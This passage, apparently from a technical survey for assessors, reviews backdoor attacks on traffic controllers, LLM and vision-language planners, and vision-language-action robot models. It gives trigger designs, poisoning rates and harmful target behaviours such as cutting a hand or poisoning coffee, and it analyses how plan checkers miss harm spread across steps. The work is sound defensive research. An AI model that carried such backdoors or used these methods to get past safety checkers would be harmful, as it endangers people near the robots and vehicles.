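Researchers have attacked traffic-signal controllers that contain no backdoor. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, showed that a group of cars could cooperate to shorten their own journeys, although the benefit shrank as more cars joined. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) considers a single person at the roadside who sends false vehicle reports to the signal. If a poisoned controller relied on such reports,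 a few radio messages might serve as the trigger, without anyone having to drive a particular manoeuvre. Tests of signal and platoon controllers should therefore include unusual combinations of reported queues, speeds and gaps.

### Searching the reachable traffic states

None of these studies searched the traffic states for an unknown trigger, so the following check is a proposal. For a three-input controller like the one on the single-lane ring, the search can be nearly complete. Dividing both speeds into steps of 0.1 metres per second up to 10 metres per second, and the gap into steps of 0.1 metres up to 30 metres, gives three million states. An ordinary computer can run a small network on all of them in minutes.

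The assessor then compares the commanded acceleration in each state with the commands in neighbouring states. At the edge of a trigger region the command should change abruptly, perhaps from hard braking to mild acceleration. Simple physics gives a second test. If the leader keeps its speed, the least braking that avoids a collision is

$$b=\frac{(v-u)^2}{2g}$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *u* the leader's speed and *g* the gap between their bumpers. For the single-lane crash, *b* is about 0.7 m/s², and for the two-lane crash about 0.95. Both backdoored controllers were speeding up, so this test would have flagged both states, including the one where the car hardly accelerated. It wouldn't flag the congestion attack, in which the car brakes for no reason, but the comparison with neighbouring states might.

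A clean network can also behave oddly in states absent from its training, such as a leader one metre ahead and driving much faster, so the search should cover only states that traffic can reach. The assessor can collect these by running a simulator in which the lead car brakes and accelerates at random within realistic limits. A clean reference controller also helps, because a jump that appears in both is probably a quirk of training.

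Once the search has found a suspicious region, the assessor needs to know whether another driver could force the car into it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, work backwards from a known trigger to find every state from which a hostile driver ahead could bring it about. Because a learned controller has no simple equations of motion, they use a simplified model of the traffic fitted to simulation data. They report that activation from the states they identified approached 100% in simulation. The assessor should start closed-loop tests from these states.

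The MetaDrive agents receive 259 numbers at each step, which makes a full grid impossible, but the assessor can vary the manoeuvre instead. Two cars with four speeds and six starting positions each give 576 runs per scene. The speed steps can be coarse because the two-car trigger worked over a wide range of speeds, but the assessor should add more starting positions because nobody has measured how exact they must be. The assessor should record steering and acceleration throughout each run, since a policy with memory may react only after the manoeuvre ends. If either changes suddenly, the assessor should repeat the run with one of the two cars removed.

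## Checking language-model planners for cars and robots

In some robots and experimental cars, a language model decides what to do and other software carries it out. Suppose a user asks a kitchen robot to wash the dishes. The model receives the request, a description of the room and a list of the actions the robot can perform, and writes a plan: walk to the kitchen, find the plate, pick it up, put it in the sink. A vision model then locates each object, and control software moves the arm. A planner built on a vision-language model takes camera images directly and may need no written description. In a car, the output is usually one choice, such as accelerating or changing lane, with a few sentences of reasoning. (VLAs skip the plan and output movements.)

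The plan is text, so a person or a program can check it before anything moves. An assessor can generate plans without a robot, so it is easy to try hundreds of requests. However, the planner takes in text and images from many sources, and a trigger can arrive through any of them.

### A word, a scene or a note in the database

In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors with three kinds of trigger. In each case, the attacker fine-tunes a language model for driving or housework and publishes it, and users adopt it because it does the task better than a general model.

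The simplest trigger is an odd phrase in the planner's text input. In a car, software writes that text, so an attacker would have to break into the running system to insert the phrase. A scenario trigger needs no break-in because the attacker can set it up on the road. For instance, the attacker leaves a grey rubbish bin in the road, and the planner chooses to accelerate.

The knowledge trigger works on planners that look up relevant notes in a database before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker adds a note that contains the trigger phrase but is factually correct, so searching the database for false statements would not find it. The note describes a particular situation, such as a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on. When the car encounters that situation, the software retrieves the note and the phrase activates the backdoor.

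The models were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2, all now old. In HighwayEnv, a simple driving simulator, the attacker wanted the planner to choose the wrong lane. In road scenes based on nuScenes and the CARLA simulator, the attacker wanted it to hit an obstacle, and in VirtualHome, a simulated household, to put a knife on the bed. The driving figures below give the share of triggered inputs for which the planner chose the attacker's action, with the models in the order above. They do not measure crashes. The VirtualHome figures are for a GPT model only.

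| Trigger | HighwayEnv | Road scenes | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase in the input | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |
| Scenario | 95%, 74%, 100% | 78%, 86%, 36% | 85% |
| Note in the database | 100%, 97%, 95% | 35.5% for each | 100% |

According to the abstract, scenario triggers succeed in more than 65% and up to 90% of cases, but the success rates in the driving results range from 36% to 100% and average 78%. The database attack did worse on the road scenes because its note described a grey bin, which is less distinctive than a red Mazda, so the software retrieved the note only 35.5% of the time. The attack succeeded whenever the software retrieved the note.

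Scenario backdoors were also easier to notice from the model's accuracy. On HighwayEnv, GPT-3.5 chose the correct lane every time after clean fine-tuning, but 78% of the time with the scenario backdoor. Jiao and colleagues call the backdoored models comparable to cleanly fine-tuned ones, which is fair for the phrase trigger but not for the scenario trigger.

Scenes similar to the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. When the researchers changed the bin's colour or replaced it with another object, the planners still gave the attacker's answer in 2% to 16% of the road scenes, and the rate reached 42% on HighwayEnv. An assessor who tries many ordinary obstacles therefore has some chance of finding the backdoor without guessing the exact trigger. In VirtualHome the trigger was any task in the kitchen, and six of the ten standard test tasks involved the kitchen, so the standard test would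 have exposed the backdoor, which made the planner put knives on the bed.

The planners also output explanations for their decisions. One explanation was that the scene "satisfies the law of gray-trash-bin-in-front" and that accelerating slightly would therefore get the car past safely. Anyone who read the log would notice that no such traffic law exists. But an attacker could presumably train the planner to produce more plausible explanations, so a sensible one isn't evidence that the planner has no backdoor.

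Jiao and colleagues tried several defences, mostly against the phrase:

- Adding random words to the fine-tuning data had no effect.
- Further fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack success rate from 100% to 58%.
- Deleting the ten most unusual words from each input cut it to 24%, but clean accuracy fell from 74% to 64% and each answer took nearly eight times as long. The scenario trigger still worked 76% of the time, since it has no unusual word.
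- Training the model to answer correctly when the phrase is present removed the backdoor completely, but the defender has to know the phrase.

Adding two correct examples to the planner's input was enough to make PaLM 2 mostly ignore the planted note, but GPT-3.5 still followed it almost every time when given ten.

### Objects that the planner sees

A physical object can trigger a backdoor in a planner that takes in images. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes BadVLMDriver, an attack on vision-language models for driving. With a red balloon in the scene, the model output an instruction to accelerate suddenly in 92% of cases. The researchers tested the attack on nuScenes and on images they collected, and report a false attack rate of 0.3%.

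If that rate means that 0.3% of ordinary images produce the attacker's answer, a car that asks the model for one decision per second would accelerate wrongly about 11 times an hour. The real number could be very different, because false activations probably cluster in particular kinds of scene. Running the model on a few hours of ordinary driving footage would still be a reasonable first test.

*BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) describes a backdoor attack on simulated household robots that plan from a first-person camera view. The trigger is an object such as a knife or a vase. A robot told to clean the room works normally until a knife comes into view, then picks it up and puts it on the sofa. Once the trigger appears, the robot follows the attacker's plan, which averages nine steps. A tester who stopped the run two or three steps into this plan might see the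 robot only walk to the knife and pick it up, which is normal when cleaning.

They attacked two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on two sets of household tasks. In the best combination, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases. The backdoored models performed ordinary tasks about as well as models fine-tuned only on clean data, and sometimes better. The backdoor also worked when the trigger object was in kinds of places missing from the training data.

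When poisoned examples were simply mixed into the training data, some models followed the attacker's plan on up to 80% of inputs without the trigger object, which a buyer would likely notice. Zhan and colleagues addressed this by adding a training stage on pairs of images that differed only in whether the object was there. This raised the F1 score, which falls with both missed and false activations, by up to 39%.

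The same kind of pair is useful for detecting backdoors. An assessor can run a task in a simulator up to some point, remove one object, replay the same actions and compare the planner's next step in the two versions. These planners receive only the current image and a written record of earlier actions, so the replay keeps a difference in the record from affecting the next step. A change of plan doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, since a clean planner that detects a knife on the floor may also plan to put it away. The robot's later actions with the knife are better evidence.

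### An extra model between planner and camera

A modular robot can have a backdoor even if its planner and vision module are clean. In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider a customer who pays an outside firm to assemble the robot's software. The firm adds a model between the planner and the vision module. This model receives the camera image and the names of the objects in the task, and normally passes the names on unchanged. When the trigger object is on the table, it changes the names, so the vision module locates the wrong objects.

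One version of the attack swaps the two object names, so "put rubbish in bin" becomes "put bin in rubbish". Another repeats the first name, which leaves the objects where they are. A third replaces the destination with something the attacker chose, such as a person. The triggers were a blue block, a pen and a yellow CD.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the swap on a small arm, the myCobot 280-Pi. When a CD was present, the arm moved a figure of a person to a board instead of moving the board to the person. They took most of their measurements on a larger arm, the UR3e, using 18 instructions and four vision models. The first version of the attack, in which they trained the added model on phone photographs, succeeded in only 17% of attempts on average. They then used GPT-4o with a hidden written instruction, and the three variants succeeded in 35%, 56% and 44% of attempts. In simulators, with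 other robot software, the success rates were 86% to 90%.

The low attack success rates on the real arm offer limited reassurance, because the robot also failed at many ordinary tasks. With two of the vision models, it completed only about a third of ordinary tasks. With the best one, Qwen-vl-max, it completed 89%, and the attack that replaces the destination succeeded 83% of the time. An attacker who wants a particular action needs a robot that can carry it out, so the same backdoor may be more dangerous in a more capable robot.

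GPT-4o also mistook a blue bin and a blue umbrella for the blue block, so objects of the same colour as the trigger can set off the attack. Wang and colleagues tried blurring, distorting and compressing the images and adding noise to them, but none of these made much difference.

The GPT-4o version is easy to find if the assessor knows where to look, because its harmful instruction is plain text in the robot's software rather than a pattern in a model's weights. Anyone who can read the instructions given to each model will find it, and the firm's refusal to show them would be a warning sign. Without that access, an assessor could still see the swap in a log of the messages between modules, where the planner sends "rubbish, bin" and the vision module receives "bin, rubbish".

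### MuTRAP and the third-party component

Many robots send their requests to a large language model on someone else's server. A company can adapt such a model to kitchens or warehouses, without changing the model itself, by using a *soft prompt*, a short sequence of learned numbers that the software puts in front of every request. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 robotics conference IROS, puts the backdoor in the soft prompt. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies its training data. Testing the server's model alone would not reveal the backdoor, because the harmful behaviour appears only when the model is used with the soft prompt.

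MuTRAP can use several trigger words that lead to different harmful plans. In one experiment, one word made the planner write steps for cutting a hand, and another made it write steps for putting a cat on the stove and turning the stove on. Each worked about 99% of the time. An attacker with several triggers can switch words if one raises suspicion, and a defender who finds one still has to look for others.

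On seven open models with two triggers each, attack success was between 97.3% and 100%. The measure gives partial credit, so a planner that produced only the first two of the three harmful steps (find a knife, grab it, cut the hand) would score 67%. This hardly matters here because the scores are so high. The "clean data accuracy" of 99.4% or more measures only how rarely harmful steps appear in plans for ordinary requests, not whether those plans work.

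The researchers ran plans for six household tasks in VirtualHome. Across five models, average success was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it. Success on individual tasks changed far more. LLaMA-2's success at working on a computer fell from 97% to 62%, while its success at watching television rose from 5% to 51%. These changes may come from ordinary differences between training runs, but checking that would require training several clean versions.

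The paper also measured how often words other than the trigger set off the harmful plan. With ten triggers taken mostly from earlier papers or chosen at random, this happened up to 71.6% of the time. With triggers that the researchers had optimised, the rate fell to 2.5%. Even at the lower rate, an assessor could look for the backdoor by trying many unusual words. If each word had an independent 2.5% chance of exposing it, trying 120 would find it with about 95% probability (1 − 0.975¹²⁰). The chances are probably not independent, so a few hundred words would be safer. This takes little time because the planner only has to write text.

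In the physical demonstration, a UR5e arm on a Segway base received the request "serve apple herical". It found the apple, put it on the cutting board, found and grabbed a toy knife, and cut a toy hand. The paper does not give the number of attempts. The trigger in the paper is "herical", and "cf" appears only among the triggers from earlier work, but press accounts, including Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* and one in Popular Science, give the trigger as "CF". These accounts also describe the language model itself as compromised, which would lead a reader to test the wrong component. Gadget quotes Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, as saying the route is realistic because many robotics companies don't train their own models and may take one from a third party with more expertise or computing power.

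### How harmless steps add up to harm

A program that looks for forbidden steps would catch "cut hand". It would not catch this plan, which comes from a set of harmful plans by the same group:

| Step | Dangerous by itself? | What is now true |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the detergent | No | The robot holds the detergent |
| Pour it into a drinking glass | Not if nobody drinks it | The glass contains detergent |
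| Put the detergent back | No | The bottle is out of the way, the glass is still full |
| Pick up the glass | No | The robot holds a glass of detergent |
| Pour it into the coffee maker | Not if the glass holds water | The next coffee is poisonous |

The danger depends on what is in the glass, which is missing from the last step. An attacker can also put ordinary tasks between the steps, such as wiping a table and turning on a lamp, before the robot returns to the glass. Filters that check motion don't help, because the arm moves the same way whether the glass holds water or detergent.

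A checker therefore has to track the state of each object, including its contents, after every step. It also needs common knowledge, such as that detergent is poisonous and that people drink what comes out of a coffee maker. Sometimes it needs information about what the user wanted, because throwing a phone in the bin is sabotage unless the phone is broken and its owner asked for that.

The harm can also be spread over two requests. If the robot fills the glass on Monday and makes coffee on Tuesday, a checker that keeps no record of earlier plans can catch the harm only if the description of the room includes what is in the glass, which a camera may not be able to detect.

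### PROTEA's detection and false alarms

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a plan is safe. The full version first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. It then judges one step at a time, and after each safe step a second call to the model updates the description. The researchers compared this with a simpler method that gives the model the whole plan and the whole description at once.

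The HarmPlan test set starts from 750 ordinary VirtualHome plans. It adds 91 harmful behaviours, such as starting a fire, harming an animal or throwing away valuables, to ordinary plans. The harmful steps are together in the easy cases, separated by two to four ordinary steps in the medium cases, and separated by five or more in the hard cases.

The paper reports recall, the share of harmful plans that the checker caught, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that were right. It gives no direct false-alarm rate for ordinary plans, but that follows from the other two if the mix of the test set is known:

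$$\text{false-alarm rate}=R\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot\frac{H}{B}$$

Here *R* is recall, *P* is precision, and *H* and *B* are the numbers of harmful and ordinary plans. The last column below is an estimate that assumes *H* = *B*.

| Checking model | Method | Harmful plans caught | Precision | Ordinary plans flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole plan | 94.0% | 90.2% | 10% |
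| GPT-4o-mini | Step by step | 92.4% | 80.7% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Whole plan | 85.5% | 96.3% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Step by step | 85.6% | 75.4% | 28% |
| Grok-3-mini | Whole plan | 95.5% | 92.9% | 7% |
| Grok-3-mini | Step by step | 94.6% | 68.9% | 43% |

For these three models, checking step by step caught few, if any, additional harmful plans and produced many more false alarms. They flagged a robot for approaching a bin or for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but safe. The method helped weaker models. Given the whole plan at once, LLaMA 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4 caught only 79%, 53% and 51% of harmful plans, and they missed more as the harmful steps moved further apart. Removing irrelevant objects raised recall by up to about 30% on the medium and hard plans, and the step-by-step version did best overall.

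Gadget quotes Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calling the defence "reasonably accurate". That is fair for the best combinations, but press coverage describes the step-by-step version, which is the worse choice for the stronger models.

Precision would also be much lower in a real home, where almost every plan is harmless. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful and the checker is GPT-OSS-120B with the whole plan, the most precise combination in the table. At a 3% false-alarm rate, it would raise over 300 false alarms for each harmful plan it caught, and the owner would probably switch it off. Asking the user to confirm a flagged plan, instead of stopping the robot, would make the checker less disruptive but wouldn't protect against a user who wants the harm.

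Altaweel and colleagues did not run the PROTEA checker on the output of a backdoored planner such as MuTRAP's. PROTEA's detection rates all come from plans in simulation. The team also used a real robot, but to show that it could carry out a harmful plan by throwing away a box with medicine inside.

Two design choices affect how far an assessor can rely on such a checker. The step-by-step version of PROTEA receives the plan and the state of the room, but not the user's request. A trigger word in the request never reaches it, which helps if the planner and the checker share a backdoor. But the checker also has no information about what the user asked for, which may be one reason the checking models missed the loss of important items more often than any other harm. Removing "irrelevant" objects can also hide a danger from the checker, such as a child standing beside the stove who doesn't appear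 in the plan.

### Testing the whole chain

A plan checker can approve a plan that the robot doesn't carry out. In TrojanRobot, the object names change after the planner has finished, so a checker placed directly after the planner would receive a harmless plan. The check has to come after the last component that can alter a step or an object's name, and it has to use a description of the room that doesn't come from any of those components.

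Before testing, the assessor should ask for a list of every part that shapes a plan: the base model, fine-tuned weights, soft prompts, written instructions, the knowledge database and any intermediate models. Tests should run on the assembled system and record the request, the retrieved notes, the plan and the messages between modules. Removing one part at a time and repeating a suspicious request helps locate the cause. For example, if the harmful plan disappears when the database is off, the assessor should examine the retrieved notes, although the fine-tuned model may still contain the backdoor that responded to them.

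A trigger search can reasonably start with a few dozen ordinary requests, testing each with several hundred odd words and phrases at different places in the text, and in scenes with and without common objects. A clean reference planner matters here too, because a nonsense word can confuse even a clean model, as in the !Imperio study. A muddled or incomplete plan may therefore come from a planner with no backdoor, but a clear, workable plan for something nobody asked for is much more suspicious, particularly if different requests produce the same plan.

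## Checking vision-language-action robot models

Unlike a language-model planner, a vision-language-action model (VLA) doesn't write a plan that a person could check before the robot moves. An assessor has to judge it mainly by what the arm does, and a backdoor's effect can look like clumsiness.

### Seven numbers per step

For an arm with a gripper, the output at each step is usually seven numbers:

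$$a=[\Delta x,\;\Delta y,\;\Delta z,\;\Delta r_x,\;\Delta r_y,\;\Delta r_z,\;g]$$

Δ*x*, Δ*y* and Δ*z* are the distances the gripper should move along each axis, the three Δ*r* values are its rotations about the same axes, and *g* opens or closes it. The movements are relative to the gripper's current position, so a small error repeated at every step adds up to a large one.

VLAs produce these numbers in two main ways. An *autoregressive* model, such as the open model OpenVLA, treats them like words in a sentence. It divides the range of each number into 256 steps and chooses the seven values one after another, so each choice depends on the earlier ones. A *flow-matching* model, such as π0, starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a whole action chunk. In training, the software mixes a demonstrated chunk *A* with random noise *ε*:

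$$A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1$$

For each mixture, the model learns the direction from the noise to the demonstration, *A* − *ε*. In use, it starts with fresh noise at τ = 0 and follows the learned direction in small steps until τ = 1. An, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowHijack*, an attack on π0, that a wrong direction near the start affects the whole calculation, so an attacker needs to corrupt only the early part.

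A flow-matching model can produce a slightly different movement each time it is given the same image. An assessor who compares its output with and without a suspect object should therefore use the same starting noise for both, or repeat the comparison many times. Otherwise the noise alone could cause a difference.

Nearly all the simulated results below come from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Researchers mostly use four of its task suites, each with ten tasks. Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which object to move, Goal varies what to do, and Long, which some papers call LIBERO-10, has longer tasks.

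### BadVLA and task failure

An attacker's simplest aim is to make the robot fail. *BadVLA* (2025) describes an attacker who trains a VLA for a customer and so controls the whole two-stage training process.

In stage one, the attacker changes only the part of the model that turns images into internal features. Training keeps the features of ordinary images close to those of the original model and pushes the features of the same images with the trigger as far away as possible. The similarity between the features of images with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point the same way.

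In stage two, the attacker freezes that part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations, which contain no wrong movements for a reviewer to find. The rest of the model never learns to handle the displaced features, so when the trigger appears, the robot's movements make no sense. The arm starts normally and then drifts off its path, so an assessor has to watch the whole run.

The researchers tested OpenVLA with three triggers: a block of pixels pasted into the image, a red mug and a red stick. The figures below are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

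| Trigger | Unmodified model, no trigger | Unmodified model, trigger present | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger present | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 97.1% | 97.1% | 95.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Mug | 97.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 1.3% | 97.8% |
| Stick | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 1.3% | 96.1% |

The objects alone barely disturbed the unmodified model, so the backdoor caused the failures. The attack success rate comes from this formula:

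$$\text{ASR}=\min\!\left(1,\;\Big(1-\frac{S_t}{B_t}\Big)\cdot\frac{S_c}{B_c}\right)\times 100\%$$

*S* is the backdoored model's task success and *B* is the unmodified model's, with *t* for runs with the trigger and *c* for clean runs. On the Long suite with the block, the backdoored model succeeded in none of the triggered runs and 95.0% of clean runs, against 96.7% of clean runs for the unmodified model. The result is (1 − 0/96.7) × 95.0/96.7 = 0.982, or 98.2%. It is 1.8 points below 100% because of the small loss of clean success.

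*BadVLA* doesn't state how many runs these percentages are based on, but nearly all the LIBERO results are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests only 60 runs per suite. The difference between 95.0% and 96.7% would then be a single run. Without a trigger, the unmodified model scored 95.0% on the Spatial suite in two of the comparisons and 96.7% in the third, so a buyer can't conclude anything from a loss of that size. A score of 95.0% would mean 57 successes in 60 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

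The evidence is weaker for SpatialVLA, a second model that the researchers tested in another simulator. Its success rates there are all 0%, 70% or 80%, which suggests ten runs per task, and seven successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 35% to 93%. The complete failure with the trigger is still clear, but there were too few runs to tell whether the backdoor harmed ordinary performance.

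Working backwards through the formula also helps explain the paper's fine-tuning results. After a model backdoored on one suite was trained on clean data from another, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 100%. Even in the 71% case, the trigger still made every run fail. The rate was lower because the model's clean success was only 70.0%, against 98.3% for the unmodified model, and 70.0/98.3 is 71.2%. The same calculation gives a triggered success of zero, or close to it, for all twelve pairs of suites. Heavy image compression and added noise didn't remove the backdoor either.

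### Chosen tasks from poisoned demonstrations

An attacker who wants a particular result has to teach the model how to achieve it. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, an attack in which the attacker only adds demonstrations to a dataset and knows nothing about the model. Human operators recorded the poisoned demonstrations in the simulator. The instruction still asked for the original task, such as putting soup in a basket, but the scene also contained a box with a toxic-material label, and the operator made the arm pick up the box and put it on the right-hand side of the table.

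Each triggered run was scored at one of three levels. At level 1 the arm touches nothing, at level 2 it tries the attacker's task but doesn't finish, and at level 3 it completes the task. At a poisoning rate of 10%, π0 reached level 3 in 97.0% of runs and OpenVLA in 58.4%. The paper's abstract gives only the 97.0% figure. OpenVLA still failed the user's task in 98.9% of runs, and in 37% it went for the toxic box but didn't finish. A failure rate alone doesn't distinguish a robot that stops from one that moves the box. Clean success didn't fall, and OpenVLA's average rose slightly, from 76.5% to 79.6%.

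Recording Level 2 is useful because the robot's skill limits the attack. When the trigger object was a knife, which is hard to grasp, OpenVLA attempted the attacker's task but failed in 59.0% of runs, and completed it in only 25.6%. A better robot, or a heavier knife with a thicker handle, might make those failed attempts succeed.

In a separate series of tests, the model completed the attacker's task in 84.9% of runs at a poisoning rate of 10%, and in 66.5% at a rate of 2%, which is one poisoned demonstration per task. At 1%, only half the tasks had a poisoned demonstration. The model then completed the attacker's task in 22.9% of runs, and the trigger worked only in the tasks that had a poisoned demonstration. Testing an object with one instruction therefore doesn't rule it out as a trigger with other instructions.

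Zhou and colleagues also varied the trigger object, a packet of cookies. OpenVLA could learn to respond to packets from a tenth to one and a half times the normal length, and completed the attacker's task in 48% to 55% of runs. A model trained on one size generally ignored the others, except that the model trained on the largest packet also responded to the normal one. Packets with the original wrapper and packets with random speckles activated each other's backdoors, but plain black and plain white packets did not. A lookalike from another shop may therefore fail to activate a backdoor that the real object would activate.

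Extra copies of the trigger made the attack less successful. With three packets on the table, the model completed the attacker's task in 27.2% of runs, compared with 62.3% with one packet. The arm often picked up a packet and then stopped, or moved back and forth between two of them. If an arm behaves this way around an object unrelated to its instruction, that object is worth testing further.

Reviewers can catch some poisoned demonstrations by comparing where the arm ends up. Grouping demonstrations by end position separated all the poisoned ones from the clean ones when the attacker's task ended in a different place. This method found none of the poisoned demonstrations when the arm picked up the cookies but put them in the same basket as the soup.

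### BackdoorVLA, with an object and a phrase

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests earlier attacks on three models under the same conditions and adds a new one, BackdoorVLA. BackdoorVLA's trigger combines an object in the scene with an odd phrase in the instruction. When both are present, the robot is meant to carry out a whole sequence of movements that the attacker chose. In the simulator, the object was a popcorn container, the phrase was "\*magic\*", and the sequence came from the same benchmark suite. The poisoning rate was 4%.

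Across OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast (a version of π0 that outputs its movements as tokens), the arm completed the chosen sequence in 58.4% of triggered runs. The average was 81.5% on the Object suite but 28.1% on the Long suite, and π0-fast's rate on the Goal suite was only 10%. The paper also gives two averages for π0-fast, 48.2% and 43.2%, apparently for the same setting. The difference comes from the Object and Goal suites.

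The phrase was a stronger trigger than the object. Models that learned the phrase alone as the trigger followed the attacker's sequence in 66.7% of runs, those that learned the object alone in 46.2%, and those that learned both in 58.4%. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA responded to the phrase every time and to the object 5.3% of the time. An and colleagues report the opposite. They say their preliminary studies on π0 found that VLAs respond only weakly to small changes in the text, so they chose visual triggers. Both results may be right for the models tested, so an assessor needs to test for both text and visual triggers.

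Li and colleagues then tried the attack on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-fast, with a blue cube and the same phrase. They trained one model to throw a piece of fried chicken in the bin and another to put it on a plate. Over 200 trials, the arm carried out the chosen sequence in 50% of triggered runs and succeeded in 60% of clean runs. This is strong evidence that the attack can work on hardware. The 60% is harder to interpret without the score of an unpoisoned model on the same arm. A robot that fails four ordinary tasks in ten would probably not reach a customer, but the failures might come from the base model or the small dataset rather than the poison.

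The BackdoorVLA paper's comparison of older attacks shows why a plain failure rate can mislead. The paper scores BadVLA by the share of triggered runs that fail, which reaches 100% for SpatialVLA on the Long suite. But in the paper's tests of BackdoorVLA, SpatialVLA completed only 14% to 23% of clean runs on that suite, so most runs would probably have failed without any trigger. The paper acknowledges that such failures may come from the model's own limits.

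One of the defences tested, a protective sentence in front of every instruction, stopped the attack completely but also kept the robot from completing any ordinary task.

### Starting poses and upside-down cups

Guo and colleagues use the arm's starting position as the trigger instead of an extra object, and suggest that a maintenance technician could set it during calibration. The attacker only wants the robot to fail, and the poisoned demonstrations pair this starting position with the reverse of every correct movement.

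The experiments used an SO-101 arm, as in the !Imperio study, and tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a peg in a hole. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the average attack success rate was 95.2% for π0 and 94.2% for OpenVLA, and clean success fell by only 1 to 2 points. The paper describes 100 trials per task, but 100 pass-or-fail trials can't produce a figure such as 98.3%, so the counting must have been different.

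The result is less certain because the paper reports no failure rate for an unpoisoned model that starts from the trigger position, and an arm that starts in an unusual place may fail without any backdoor. Some of the simulated results are also poor evidence of an attack. On the Long suite, a poisoned version of ACT, one of the smaller models, completed 48.3% of clean runs and so failed 51.7%. Its attack success rate was 45.7%. If that is the share of triggered runs that failed, as the paper's definition suggests, the trigger did not make the model fail more often.

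FlowHijack uses the state of an ordinary object, such as an upside-down cup, as its trigger. The attacker fine-tunes π0 and publishes the result as an improved version. An and colleagues tested two harmful behaviours. In one, the arm moves to a fixed pose and stays there, and in the other, every movement is slightly off, so the gripper misses. The training also keeps the triggered movements at about their usual speed, so a check for sudden or fast movements may not detect them.

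With the upside-down cup and the slight offset, the task failed in 64.4% of runs on Long, 73.1% on Object, 91.1% on Spatial and 100% on Goal, though another table in the paper gives 100% for Spatial. BadVLA's method, adapted to the same trigger, made the task fail in only 11% of runs on Goal and 13% on Spatial. An and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that processes images has learned to treat upright and upside-down cups as nearly the same, which would make BadVLA's first stage difficult.

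The backdoor depended on the cup being upside down, but hardly on its position or size. On the Goal suite, only about 10% of runs failed when the cup was upright or on its side, so a tester who used the right cup but stood it upright would see little sign of the backdoor. Moving the upside-down cup, or resizing it to between half and double its original size, left the failure rate at 95% or more.

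Scenes can also serve as triggers. The paper's examples include a potted plant in the background and a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt. The same person often runs all the tests, perhaps in the same clothes, and would be unlikely to think to vary their shirt.

### Poisoning one demonstration in a hundred

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, asked how little poisoned data an attacker needs to make a robot carry out a whole chosen task. They repeated the GoBA and BackdoorVLA attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%. On four models, the average share of triggered runs that completed the attacker's task was 7.7% to 17.9%. Their own attack reached 75.3% to 80.3% at the same poisoning rate.

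Unlike in the earlier attacks, the attacker adjusts the trigger object's surface, size and position until the model responds to it strongly, then trains the model so that the many clean demonstrations don't cancel what it learns from the few poisoned ones. Both steps require control of the model and its training, so someone who can only upload demonstrations is still closer to the 8–18% results than to the 75–80% ones. For a downloaded checkpoint or an outside fine-tuning service, an audit that finds 99% clean data is weak evidence that the model is safe.

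A backdoor's success depends on the task the attacker chooses as well as the poisoning rate. In the !Imperio study, three poisoned demonstrations were enough to freeze an arm completely. Making an arm find, grip, carry and place the wrong object is harder because the model has to learn a long series of correct movements.

### The results side by side

The simulated figures in this table are averages over the four LIBERO suites. "Clean success" gives the backdoored model's figure, with an unpoisoned model's in brackets where the study reports one.

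| Attack and trigger | Model | Poisoning rate | Clean success | Attack success | What counts as attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, mug | OpenVLA | Not given (attacker runs the training) | 96.7% (97.5%) | 97.8% | The formula above |
| GoBA, labelled box | OpenVLA | 10% | 79.6% (76.5%) | 58.4% | Chosen task completed |
| GoBA, labelled box | π0 | 10% | 94.9% (94.2%) | 97.0% | Chosen task completed |
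| BackdoorVLA, container and phrase | OpenVLA | 4% | 87.6% | 75.4% | Chosen sequence completed |
| BackdoorVLA, container and phrase | SpatialVLA | 4% | 61.0% | 51.6% | Chosen sequence completed |
| BackdoorVLA, container and phrase | π0-fast | 4% | 75.5% | 48.2% | Chosen sequence completed |
| BackdoorVLA, cube and phrase | π0-fast, real arm | 4% | 60% | 50% | Chosen sequence completed |
| State Backdoor, starting pose | OpenVLA, real arm | 10% | 91.8% (92.7%) | 94.2% | Task failed |
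| State Backdoor, starting pose | π0, real arm | 10% | 96.1% (98.3%) | 95.2% | Task failed |
| FlowHijack, upside-down cup | π0 | Not given (attacker runs the training) | 93.9% (94.2%) | 82.2% | Task failed |
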